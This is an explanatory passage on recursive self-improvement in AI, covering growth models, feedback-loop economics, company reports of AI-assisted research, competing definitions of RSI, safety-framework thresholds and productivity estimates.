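Suppose the generation time halves with each round, from 12 months to 6, 3, 1.5 and so on, and each round adds just one point of ability. The first five rounds end after 12, 18, 21, 22.5 and 23.25 months, and infinitely many rounds fit into 24 months. Ability, which starts at 1, therefore becomes infinite at two years, even though the gain per round stays constant. Almost all of the growth happens at the very end. The 20th round finishes about a minute before the two years are up, when ability is still only 21, and the 30th round takes about a twentieth of a second.

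In 1985 Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI, described a case like this, in which AI systems speed up the chips they run on, as Yudkowsky's simulated engineers do. If the first doubling of speed takes two years and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Chalmers adds a 10 percent increase in intelligence to every doubling, so both speed and intelligence would become infinite within those four years if physics allowed it.

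Shrinking generation times are not enough for a chain to reach infinity in a finite time, however much it gains in each round. Suppose the rounds take a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on. After 12,367 rounds, each round takes less than an hour, but ten years have passed, and the total time continues to grow without limit.

If the nth round instead takes 1/n^1.01 years, which is only slightly less, the total time is finite. Ability then becomes infinite even if the nth round adds only 1/n of a point, but this takes about 100 years. The theorem classifies chains by whether they ever reach infinite ability, not by how fast they improve.

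The condition on ability can fail too. Suppose each generation in Chalmers's chain with gains of 10, 5, 2.5 percent and so on took half as long as the one before. Infinitely many generations would fit into a finite time, but ability would level off only about 21 percent above the start.

### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

Economists' models of AI progress usually have the form dy/dt = y^r, in which any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity in finite time. Ord shows that this is a property of that particular equation. Even some continuous equations, such as dy/dt = y log y, allow faster-than-exponential growth that stays finite at every point in time.

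If dy/dt = y², each doubling of y takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. If dy/dt = y log y, the doubling times shrink roughly in the proportions 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, whose sum is infinite. Then y grows doubly exponentially, meaning that the exponent itself grows exponentially, but it never becomes infinite. The inventor Ray Kurzweil preferred an equation of this type because he found it hard to explain how infinite knowledge could come from a finite world.

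Only a narrow range of continuous equations produces growth that is faster than exponential but never infinite, but such growth becomes the normal case once generations take time. It occurs if the percentage gains keep growing and the generation time cannot fall below some minimum, however small. For example, suppose an AI's ability grows by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the month after that. If the pattern continues, ability rises about 310-fold in a year, compared with about threefold at a steady 10 percent a month, but it doesn't reach infinity on any date.

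The doubling time of ability can be misleading here. In the chain that goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806 in yearly rounds, the doubling time falls from 12 months to about 7.6, 4.3 and 2.2, and continues toward zero, even though the generation time stays at one year. Ord suggests that governments might require the leading companies to report their generation times, since these determine whether infinite growth is even mathematically possible.

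Ord thinks it highly unlikely that anyone can bring generation times arbitrarily close to zero, because the slower kinds of improvement would soon hold back the faster ones. He therefore expects that an intelligence explosion might go through several phases. Ability would first grow exponentially at the speed of human research. As AI took over more of the work, generation times would fall and growth would become faster than exponential. Once generation times reached their minimum, growth would be exponential again, but at a much higher rate, before levelling off near some limit.

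Growth in the faster exponential phase could be extreme. If each generation doubles ability and takes a year, ability doubles every year. If generation time fell to a minimum of one month, ability would grow 4,096-fold every year. Ord stresses that even a constant tenfold speed-up, with no change in the shape of the curve, would fit a decade of progress into each year and bring many of the same dangers.

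An infinite score may also be less impressive than it sounds, depending on what is measured. If the measure is the average time a system works before making a mistake, a system needs only to reach 100 percent reliability on a certain kind of task to score infinity on those tasks.

### The research-growth equation

Ord's theorem leaves open how large the gains will be. For this, economists often start from an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995. In it, A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and c is a constant:

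dA/dt = c × L^λ × A^(1−β).

The exponent λ (lambda) is at most 1 and accounts for duplicated work. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast. The exponent β (beta) is above 0 and accounts for ideas becoming harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, c × L^λ / A^β. If the number of researchers stays the same, this rate falls as A rises. Technology still improves, but more slowly than exponentially.

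Human research has escaped this slowdown by adding researchers. AI could add them automatically. If A is the efficiency of AI software and a company runs AI researchers on a fixed stock of chips, doubling A lets the same chips run twice as many researchers. L is then proportional to A, and the equation becomes

dA/dt = constant × A^(1+λ−β).

The percentage growth rate rises if λ is greater than β and falls if λ is smaller. Suppose λ is 0.5. When efficiency doubles, the extra researchers speed up the work by about 41 percent. If β is 0.25, the added difficulty offsets only part of this speedup, and the growth rate rises by 19 percent. If β is 0.75, the added difficulty more than offsets the speedup, and the growth rate falls by 16 percent. In both cases AI does all the research, and each improvement adds to the research force for the next.

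This uses two numbers to express the question Thorstad's objection left open, which is whether research can outpace rising difficulty. As Ord points out, the researchers here become more numerous but no more intelligent, so the calculation may understate what a chain of better models could do. It also leaves out generation time, which is why its accelerating cases all go to infinity.

### When AI help produces acceleration

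Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed recent treatment in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They avoid "RSI" as a technical term and ask when there is a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI is enough to speed up progress without any growth in outside inputs such as human labor or computing power. Acceleration here means a rising percentage growth rate, so a chain with steady percentage gains doesn't qualify.

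The paper's basic measure is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers need half as much computing power to train a model of a given ability. Higher efficiency affects further progress in two ways. Earlier discoveries can make later ones easier or harder to find, and more efficient training produces more capable models, which help find further improvements. The paper calls this second effect the core feedback loop.

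They express each link as an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1 percent change in another. They multiply the elasticities along each loop to get its strength, then add the strengths together. Suppose 1 percent more efficiency makes models 0.8 percent more capable, and 1 percent more capability increases annual progress by 0.5 percent. The core loop then has a strength of 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.4. If the direct effect of earlier discoveries is 0.3, the total is 0.7.

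The percentage growth rate rises only if the total is above 1. With a total of 0.7, efficiency that is 1 percent higher brings only 0.7 percent more new progress, so despite the feedback, new progress shrinks as a percentage of what already exists. If the second link in the core loop were 1 instead of 0.5, the total would be 1.1, and the growth rate would rise.

Fully automated research therefore need not accelerate. Cunningham and colleagues dispute Good's word "unquestionably" on these grounds, because ideas may become harder to find or some other input may limit progress. A chain could also accelerate while people still do part of the work, if the models contribute enough.

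The elasticities can also change, which would produce a growth spurt instead of lasting acceleration. Suppose training has two necessary parts that each use 50 units of resources, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduces that part's use to zero, the total falls only from 100 to 50, so efficiency can at most double. Some algorithms also have little room for improvement. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

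Computing power may be another limit. Some algorithmic improvements help mainly in very large training runs, and the paper gives an extreme example in which ability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. If T stays at 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles ability from 50 to 100. Raising A further has no effect until the company gets more chips.

More capable models can also bring in more revenue, which can buy more chips and data for building their successors. This feedback loop could produce acceleration even if algorithmic research alone would not. Politics can have the opposite effect. The paper reports that local opposition stopped at least 20 American data center projects in the first three months of 2026. If opposition grows as AI becomes more capable, it would be negative feedback of the kind Goetz had in mind, and an AI could not easily remove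 it.

Acceleration may also be confined to narrow abilities. AI could quickly get better at improving algorithms, where a computer can check the results, but improve more slowly at work that is harder to judge. The core loop could then accelerate without a similar acceleration in the wider economy.

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, and assume that algorithmic efficiency and total research effort have both tripled each year. On these assumptions, acceleration sustains itself if one extra point on the index makes AI research at least 15 percent more productive.

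The best available figure is about a 9 percent productivity gain per point, which is below the threshold. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, and Anthropic's staff later estimated that AI made them four times as productive. Reaching the threshold would have taken roughly a tenfold increase over those 16 points, and the paper considers even the fourfold estimate very likely too high.

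This margin is unreliable because the threshold depends heavily on uncertain inputs. The paper also lists an estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year. With that figure, the same formula gives a threshold of about 7 percent, below the 9 percent. Faster growth in research effort would raise the threshold again. Cunningham and colleagues also think that each extra point has recently been adding more to productivity than before, and two of them write in a note for METR that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

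## Whether today's model generations meet the definitions

Those estimates depend on how much current models contribute to AI research. Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic and OpenAI, which have both published accounts of how their staff use AI to build the next models.

### What models do for their successors

AI now writes most of the leading companies' code and does a growing share of their research. *When AI builds itself*, published by Anthropic in June 2026, gives the most detailed account. It reports that Claude wrote 80 percent of the code that staff merged into the company's codebase. Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90 percent or more when scripts and experimental code are included. Claude also reviews every proposed change. Anthropic tested this reviewer on old code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's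 website.

Some of the work is closer to research. In a project that Anthropic published in April, Claude agents looked for ways to let a weak model supervise a stronger one. A score of 0 percent meant the strong model did only as well as its weak supervisor, and 100 percent meant it did as well as if it had trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23 percent in about a week. The agents reached 97 percent after 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment themselves, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

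OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes a similar change. Until June, the agents in OpenAI's research organization ran for fewer hours in total than its people worked. By mid-August they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. An hour of an agent's running time may be worth much more or much less than an hour of a person's work. OpenAI says it now has an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

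High-level planning was still a minimal share of what the agents wrote. More than half of their successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. People at OpenAI still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up a system.

The newest account is a video that Anthropic made for investors in November, before its shares went on sale. Willison (2026), a software developer's blog, transcribes part of it. Getting Claude to run on a new type of chip used to take dozens of engineers several months. This year, the company's Mythos model got Claude running on AMD chips in three days with almost no human help. Anthropic expects that Claude will eventually discover "compute multipliers" (methods for training an equally able model with less computing power) by itself. Although companies have reason to sound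 optimistic in such a video, Anthropic says only that it is approaching RSI.

### The definitions in use

Anthropic uses RSI to mean an AI system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously. Others set a similar standard. Richard Socher, whose new company is called Recursive Superintelligence, wants to automate the whole process of having, implementing and validating research ideas. Helen Toner, who directs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), told the news site TechCrunch, in an article also titled *RSI Is the New AGI*, that the classic definition requires "that there are no humans needed". Today's chain of models meets none of these standards because people still choose the problems and judge the results.

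OpenAI has also used a much weaker definition of RSI. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for federal law, explains the term as AI development that AI itself accelerates, and reports "early signs" of it in today's systems. The present chain meets this definition, but so would a chain in which AI only sped programmers up slightly by completing their lines of code. Three months later, OpenAI used the same term for a distant endpoint, writing that it does not yet know how to get safely to "full RSI". Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said on a podcast that RSI is "a continuum", but that people usually use the term to mean a level of acceleration that the industry has not reached.

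CSET uses another term, "AI R&D automation", for the weaker idea. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a July 2025 workshop of AI researchers, forecasters and policy experts, defines the term as any use of AI that accelerates AI research and development, with full automation as the extreme. Toner can therefore say without contradiction that companies are automating their research and that this is not yet RSI.

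Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, defines three milestones by what would happen if someone removed the people or the AIs. Cotra's newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, explains them as follows:

- **Adequacy:** without people, the AIs would still make some progress, however slowly.
- **Parity:** removing the AIs would slow progress more than removing the people.
- **Supremacy:** removing the people would speed progress up.

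Farming has not reached adequacy, the first milestone. Removing machines would probably cut yields by well over 90 percent, but removing people would cut them to zero because no one would operate the tractors. Cotra's best guess in the first half of 2026 was that AI research had not reached adequacy either. If agents had to do everything, they would probably get stuck and progress would stop within weeks. However, Cotra would not have been shocked to learn that they had already passed this milestone. A company has no reason to hand its research to AIs that can barely do it, so adequacy could arrive without anyone noticing. Cotra expected adequacy within a couple of years, parity perhaps two years later, and supremacy within a year of parity.

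| Definition | Does the present chain qualify? | Deciding fact |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: AI designs and develops its successor autonomously | No | People choose the goals |
| Toner: no humans needed | No | Agents still need human direction |
| Cotra: adequacy | Probably not | No one has tried research without people |
| Cotra: parity | Almost certainly not | Progress would probably stop without people |
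| OpenAI: AI accelerates AI development | Yes | AI speeds up coding and experiments |
| Toner and colleagues: AI R&D automation | Yes, partly | AI speeds up coding and experiments |

Some writers have described an intermediate stage. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote in October 2025 that the field had not reached self-improving AI but had reached "AI that improves bits of the next AI", according to Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* By May 2026, he judged that AI could automate a major component of AI research and development (Clark, 2026, *Automating AI Research*). In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Weston and Foerster (2025) use "co-improvement" for people and AIs doing AI research together, and recommend it as a safer and more achievable goal than self-improvement. Clark's 2025 description and "co-improvement"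 both fit the present chain better than "recursive self-improvement" in its strict sense.

### Laws and safety frameworks

There does not seem to be a legal definition that could settle the matter. Toner and colleagues found in January 2026 that the first transparency laws for leading AI companies did not focus on how far the companies had automated their research. In September, OpenAI argued that the law should require companies to track their progress toward RSI publicly, and promised to keep reporting its own progress even if the law does not. For now, companies can choose their own measures and terminology.

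Companies also write safety frameworks, which list dangerous abilities and what the company will do if a model acquires them. For self-improvement, these frameworks set thresholds for the speed of progress. A forum post, *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, explains that OpenAI's highest threshold requires models to improve at five times the normal pace for several months, while Anthropic's requires only twice the normal pace. The post objects that OpenAI defines neither "generational improvement" nor "several months", and that its threshold would come too late. Seven months at five times the normal pace would produce nearly three years of progress.

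Neither threshold measures recursion. If one model doubled the speed of research at its company and every later model helped exactly as much, the company would cross Anthropic's threshold even though its models had stopped getting better at designing their successors. A company could also stay below both thresholds while each of its models was a slightly better designer than the last.

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic used a different test: whether its model Opus 4.6 could easily do the jobs of entry-level researchers. METR (2026) reviewed the report and pointed out that AI could substantially accelerate research before automating all of it. METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer in its staff survey as a "no". In a later survey of 18 engineers, five thought that Mythos Preview, with better software around it, could soon replace a mid-level engineer. Respondents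 said its weaknesses included managing vague, week-long tasks, understanding the organization's priorities, and taste.

### Telling amplification from speed

Fast progress can have other causes than AI, such as more chips and more staff. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, published in September, proposes a way to tell whether improvements are amplifying themselves. The mathematical model has four main quantities:

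- **Recursive gain, a:** how much a small improvement in AI's research ability could raise the productivity of later research. This is the strength of the feedback.
- **Operational closure, χ (chi):** the fraction of this potential gain that survives testing, training and all the other steps between a research result and a working successor.
- **Frontier hardening, σ (sigma):** how much harder further progress becomes as AI improves.
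- **Cycle delay, τ (tau):** how long it takes for an improvement to come back as greater research ability.

The first three give a reproduction number,

R = χa/σ,

which works much like Yudkowsky's k for a nuclear reactor. Suppose an improvement could make later research 6 percent more productive, but only half of this gain survives the development process. If the improvement also makes further progress 2 percent harder, R is 0.5 × 6/2, or 1.5. If it makes further progress 4 percent harder, R is 0.75.

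If one of two identical companies makes a lucky discovery that puts it slightly ahead, its lead grows from one cycle to the next when R is above 1 and shrinks when R is below 1. In the basic model, doubling a company's research effort doesn't change R, because the company solves both easy and hard problems twice as fast. A company with enormous resources can therefore improve its models quickly even if R is below 1, and a small one can improve slowly even if R is above 1, so a steep benchmark curve doesn't show whether R is above 1.

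The cycle delay limits how fast the lead grows, but doesn't affect whether it grows. However much effort the company adds, the lead can grow by at most a factor of R in each cycle. With an R of 1.5 and a cycle of half a year, the lead can grow by at most a factor of 2.25 in a year. To go faster, the company would have to shorten the cycle or raise R.

Burtsev illustrates the model with scenarios that use assumed, not measured, settings. In one, R stays below 1 throughout, so the feedback never amplifies itself, yet AI reaches a level comparable to human experts 2.7 years sooner than it would with no feedback, and a much higher level 22 years sooner. In another, R starts at 0.75, rises slightly above 1 as more of AI's work reaches its successors, and then falls below 1 again because the remaining problems are harder. This brief amplification leaves the models permanently ahead of where they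 would have been.

Amplification can also occur across a field when no single company achieves it. Suppose each improvement at company A leads to further improvements worth 0.7 times as much at A and, through published results, 0.4 times as much at company B. Suppose improvements at B have the same effects on B and A. Within each company, R is 0.7, so improvement would die out if either worked alone. For the two together, R is 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1, so improvement amplifies. Measuring one company would miss this, which supports Tyler's objection to testing Intel alone.

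In Burtsev's scenario of three companies that share a lot, AI takes 2.8 years to get from the expert level to the much higher one. With three secretive companies it takes 6.1 years, even though they put in more effort and have shorter cycles. The amount of sharing is again an assumption, and real companies keep many of their methods secret.

Nobody knows whether R is above or below 1 for the present chain. Burtsev writes that the available evidence does not separate the strength of the feedback from the share that reaches successors or the growing difficulty of the research. The companies' accounts give some hints about the share that reaches successors. Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck and that its staff have far more new ideas than they can pursue, so some of what its models could contribute is going unused.

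This way of judging a chain also differs from Toner's because it does not depend on whether people are involved. A company whose staff check everything could have a high χ if they check it quickly, and a fully automated company could have a low χ if most of its agents' results failed their tests.

### From lines of code to research progress

Researchers have measured how much AI speeds up its users more than any other part of the loop, but the figure that gets the most attention is about the amount of code produced. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says the true gain in productivity is almost certainly smaller. Epoch AI had AI models estimate how long an experienced developer would need to reproduce changes to OpenAI's public Codex software without AI. On a small but growing share of days, one contributor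 produced more than 24 hours' worth of work by this estimate.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher's note from July, tries to work out what eight times as much code means for research. It assumes that a researcher's output is

code^β × other work^(1−β),

where β is the share of time that researchers spent on coding before AI. With a β of one half and no change in the other work, eight times as much code raises output by the square root of 8, or about 2.8 times.

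The result stays between about 2.75 and 2.9 for a wide range of assumptions about how well extra code can make up for a lack of other work. If code is a poor substitute, researchers would move their time from coding to other work, so they could have produced eight times as much code only if AI had sped up coding enormously. That speedup would have freed a lot of time for the rest of their work. If code is a good substitute, they would spend most of their time on it, and a smaller speedup would explain the same increase.

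The quality of the code matters more. If AI mostly speeds up low-stakes code, the estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also use more lines to do the same job. In an experiment in early 2025, developers wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI, although this figure is very uncertain. Correcting for that as well lowers the estimate to about 2. On the other hand, the calculation assumes that AI doesn't help with the rest of a researcher's work. Kwa's central guess is that coding agents have made Anthropic's researchers about 2.5 times as productive, and others at METR disagree.

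A company's overall progress rises by less than this because it also depends on computing power. Kwa uses a formula of Greenblatt's in which progress is proportional to

labor^0.55 × computing power^0.45.

If researchers become 2.83 times as productive, progress becomes only 1.77 times as fast. Doubling the pace of progress would require them to become about 3.5 times as productive. This may explain how Anthropic could write in April that AI's contribution was "well short of" a doubling of its overall pace, even if its researchers were already more than twice as productive. In the same formula, the threefold yearly growth in computing power speeds up progress by a factor of about 1.6 a year without any help from AI. Much of the acceleration at AI companies could therefore come from growth in computing power.

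The other evidence varies widely. The fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported comes from a March 2026 poll of 130 people on its research teams, and Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) asked technical workers how much AI increased the value of their work. They estimated 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew how often people overestimate the gains from AI.

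In April, METR studied a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The contest measures research progress directly. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, 82 improvements had made the training 33 times as fast, and each further 1 percent speedup took about 16 hours of human work. AI agents had made only small contributions. METR also let six AI models try to improve a version from March, with up to $10,000 each to spend. By then, people had found the easiest improvements.

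Randomized experiments should give the best evidence, because they compare similar tasks with and without AI. In METR's experiment in early 2025, experienced open-source developers took about 20 percent longer when they could use AI, yet believed it had made them about 20 percent faster. METR (2026) reported in February that a follow-up could not establish how much this effect had changed. Many developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and those who ran several agents at once could not reliably record how long each task took. METR thinks AI now speeds developers up, probably by more than the follow-up measured.

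### Taking the newest model away

These studies compare working with AI to working without it. For recursion, it is more relevant to compare newer models with older ones, by asking how much a company's progress would slow if its staff had only last year's models.

No company has published such a test, but Anthropic runs a small version of it whenever it releases a model. It gives each model the same code for training a small AI model and asks for the fastest version that still passes the same checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The starting code leaves a lot of room for improvement, so the results are weak evidence about the speed of real training runs, but they do show that the newer model is much better at one part of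 building a successor.

Anthropic has also compared models on research judgment. It collected 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken an unhelpful direction, and asked several models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged the answers. The answer from Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, was rated better than the researcher's choice 51 percent of the time, and Mythos Preview's was rated better 64 percent of the time. But at 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were rated better only about 20 percent of the time.

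If RSI means improvement that also raises the ability to make further improvements, these results are evidence that it has begun in some parts of the work. They don't show how much the improved ability matters to a whole company.

The survey figures allow a rough guess at how much progress would slow without the newer models. If AI made technical workers 1.3 times as productive in March 2025 and twice as productive in March 2026, going back to the older models would cut their productivity by 35 percent. In Greenblatt's formula, that would slow progress by about 21 percent. Anthropic's code figures give a somewhat larger slowdown. If the company's output of code per person fell from 8 times the old level to 2.5 times, where it was at the end of 2025, progress would slow by about 27 percent in Kwa's simple model. Both results depend on doubtful inputs, but they suggest much stronger feedback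 than Yudkowsky's guess of about 6 percent for Intel's engineers.

OpenAI came close to an accidental test in August 2026. Early evidence that its new Astra model might have dangerous hacking abilities led the company to restrict work on it to more secure research environments. In the following week, the computing power allocated to models of Astra's class fell by 59 percent, but increased work on other models offset about 85 percent of the drop. These figures cover training models and running experiments on them, so they do not measure how much less the researchers achieved when Astra was harder to use as an assistant.

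A proper test would give some research teams last year's models for a few months and compare their results with those of similar teams using current models. METR's experience suggests that many researchers would object to being given the older models.

### Friction in the loop

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepts that models have become central to AI development but does not expect this to produce an explosion. *Lossy self-improvement*, an essay in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, attributes three assumptions to believers in RSI: that the loop is closed, so models can keep producing better models; that it amplifies itself, so each model brings a larger improvement than the last; and that it keeps running without losing efficiency. Lambert thinks friction undermines all three, and expects progress to look closer to linear than exponential in hindsight.

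One source of friction is that agents are good at improving a single number, while the best researchers balance many goals at once. A model with a better score on a standard training measure isn't always more useful to people. Lambert also recalls that AutoML, an earlier attempt to automate the design of AI models, caused excitement but never changed Lambert's work as a doctoral student. A second source is that each additional agent helps less. A researcher can gain a lot from three or four agents, and some can make use of 30 or 40, but few people could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Finally, people will keep competing for expensive computing power, and company leaders are unlikely to leave billions of dollars' worth of it to AI.

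OpenAI's data fit part of this argument, since its agents did little planning and often needed help with longer tasks. But acceleration doesn't require an assumption as strong as Lambert's third. A loop can lose half of every potential gain and still amplify itself, as in the example where R was 1.5. Losses would prevent this only if they were large compared with the strength of the feedback, and Lambert does not estimate either.

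Anthropic replies to a similar objection, that the work humans still do matters most. It argues that great new ideas in AI come years apart, and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. Even if Claude never learned to choose good problems, it says, each researcher could direct far more work than before. Anthropic also suspects that models will eventually acquire research taste, as they have other abilities they once lacked. Its main evidence is the rise from 51 to 64 percent, but the 20 percent result is a reason for caution.

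Others expect the loop to become much stronger once AI does all the research. Eth and Davidson (2025) argue from past data in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that feedback could then outweigh diminishing returns. Their argument doesn't answer Lambert's doubt that AI will get that far. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from February 2026, extrapolates the length of tasks that models can complete. If the trend continued, models in early 2028 could do tasks that take a person about six months. The author thinks this would roughly double the pace of research inside AI companies, and that progress would accelerate from there. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, wrote in *An Alien Mind* in September that internal results gave him a "strong expectation" that the current speed of progress could continue into RSI.

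Toner and colleagues found that the workshop's participants could interpret the same evidence in opposite ways. At the time, models had trouble operating a mouse and keyboard. People who expected slow progress took this as a sign of how limited the models' general intelligence was. People who expected fast progress blamed the software that connected the models to the computer, and thought performance would jump once someone fixed it. When AI automated more research tasks, those who expected fast progress saw an accelerating loop, while the skeptics suspected that AI was only finishing the easy tasks and would soon reach the hard ones. Some also thought research would keep creating new kinds of work that only people could do, so AI could make research much faster every year and people would still be central to it.
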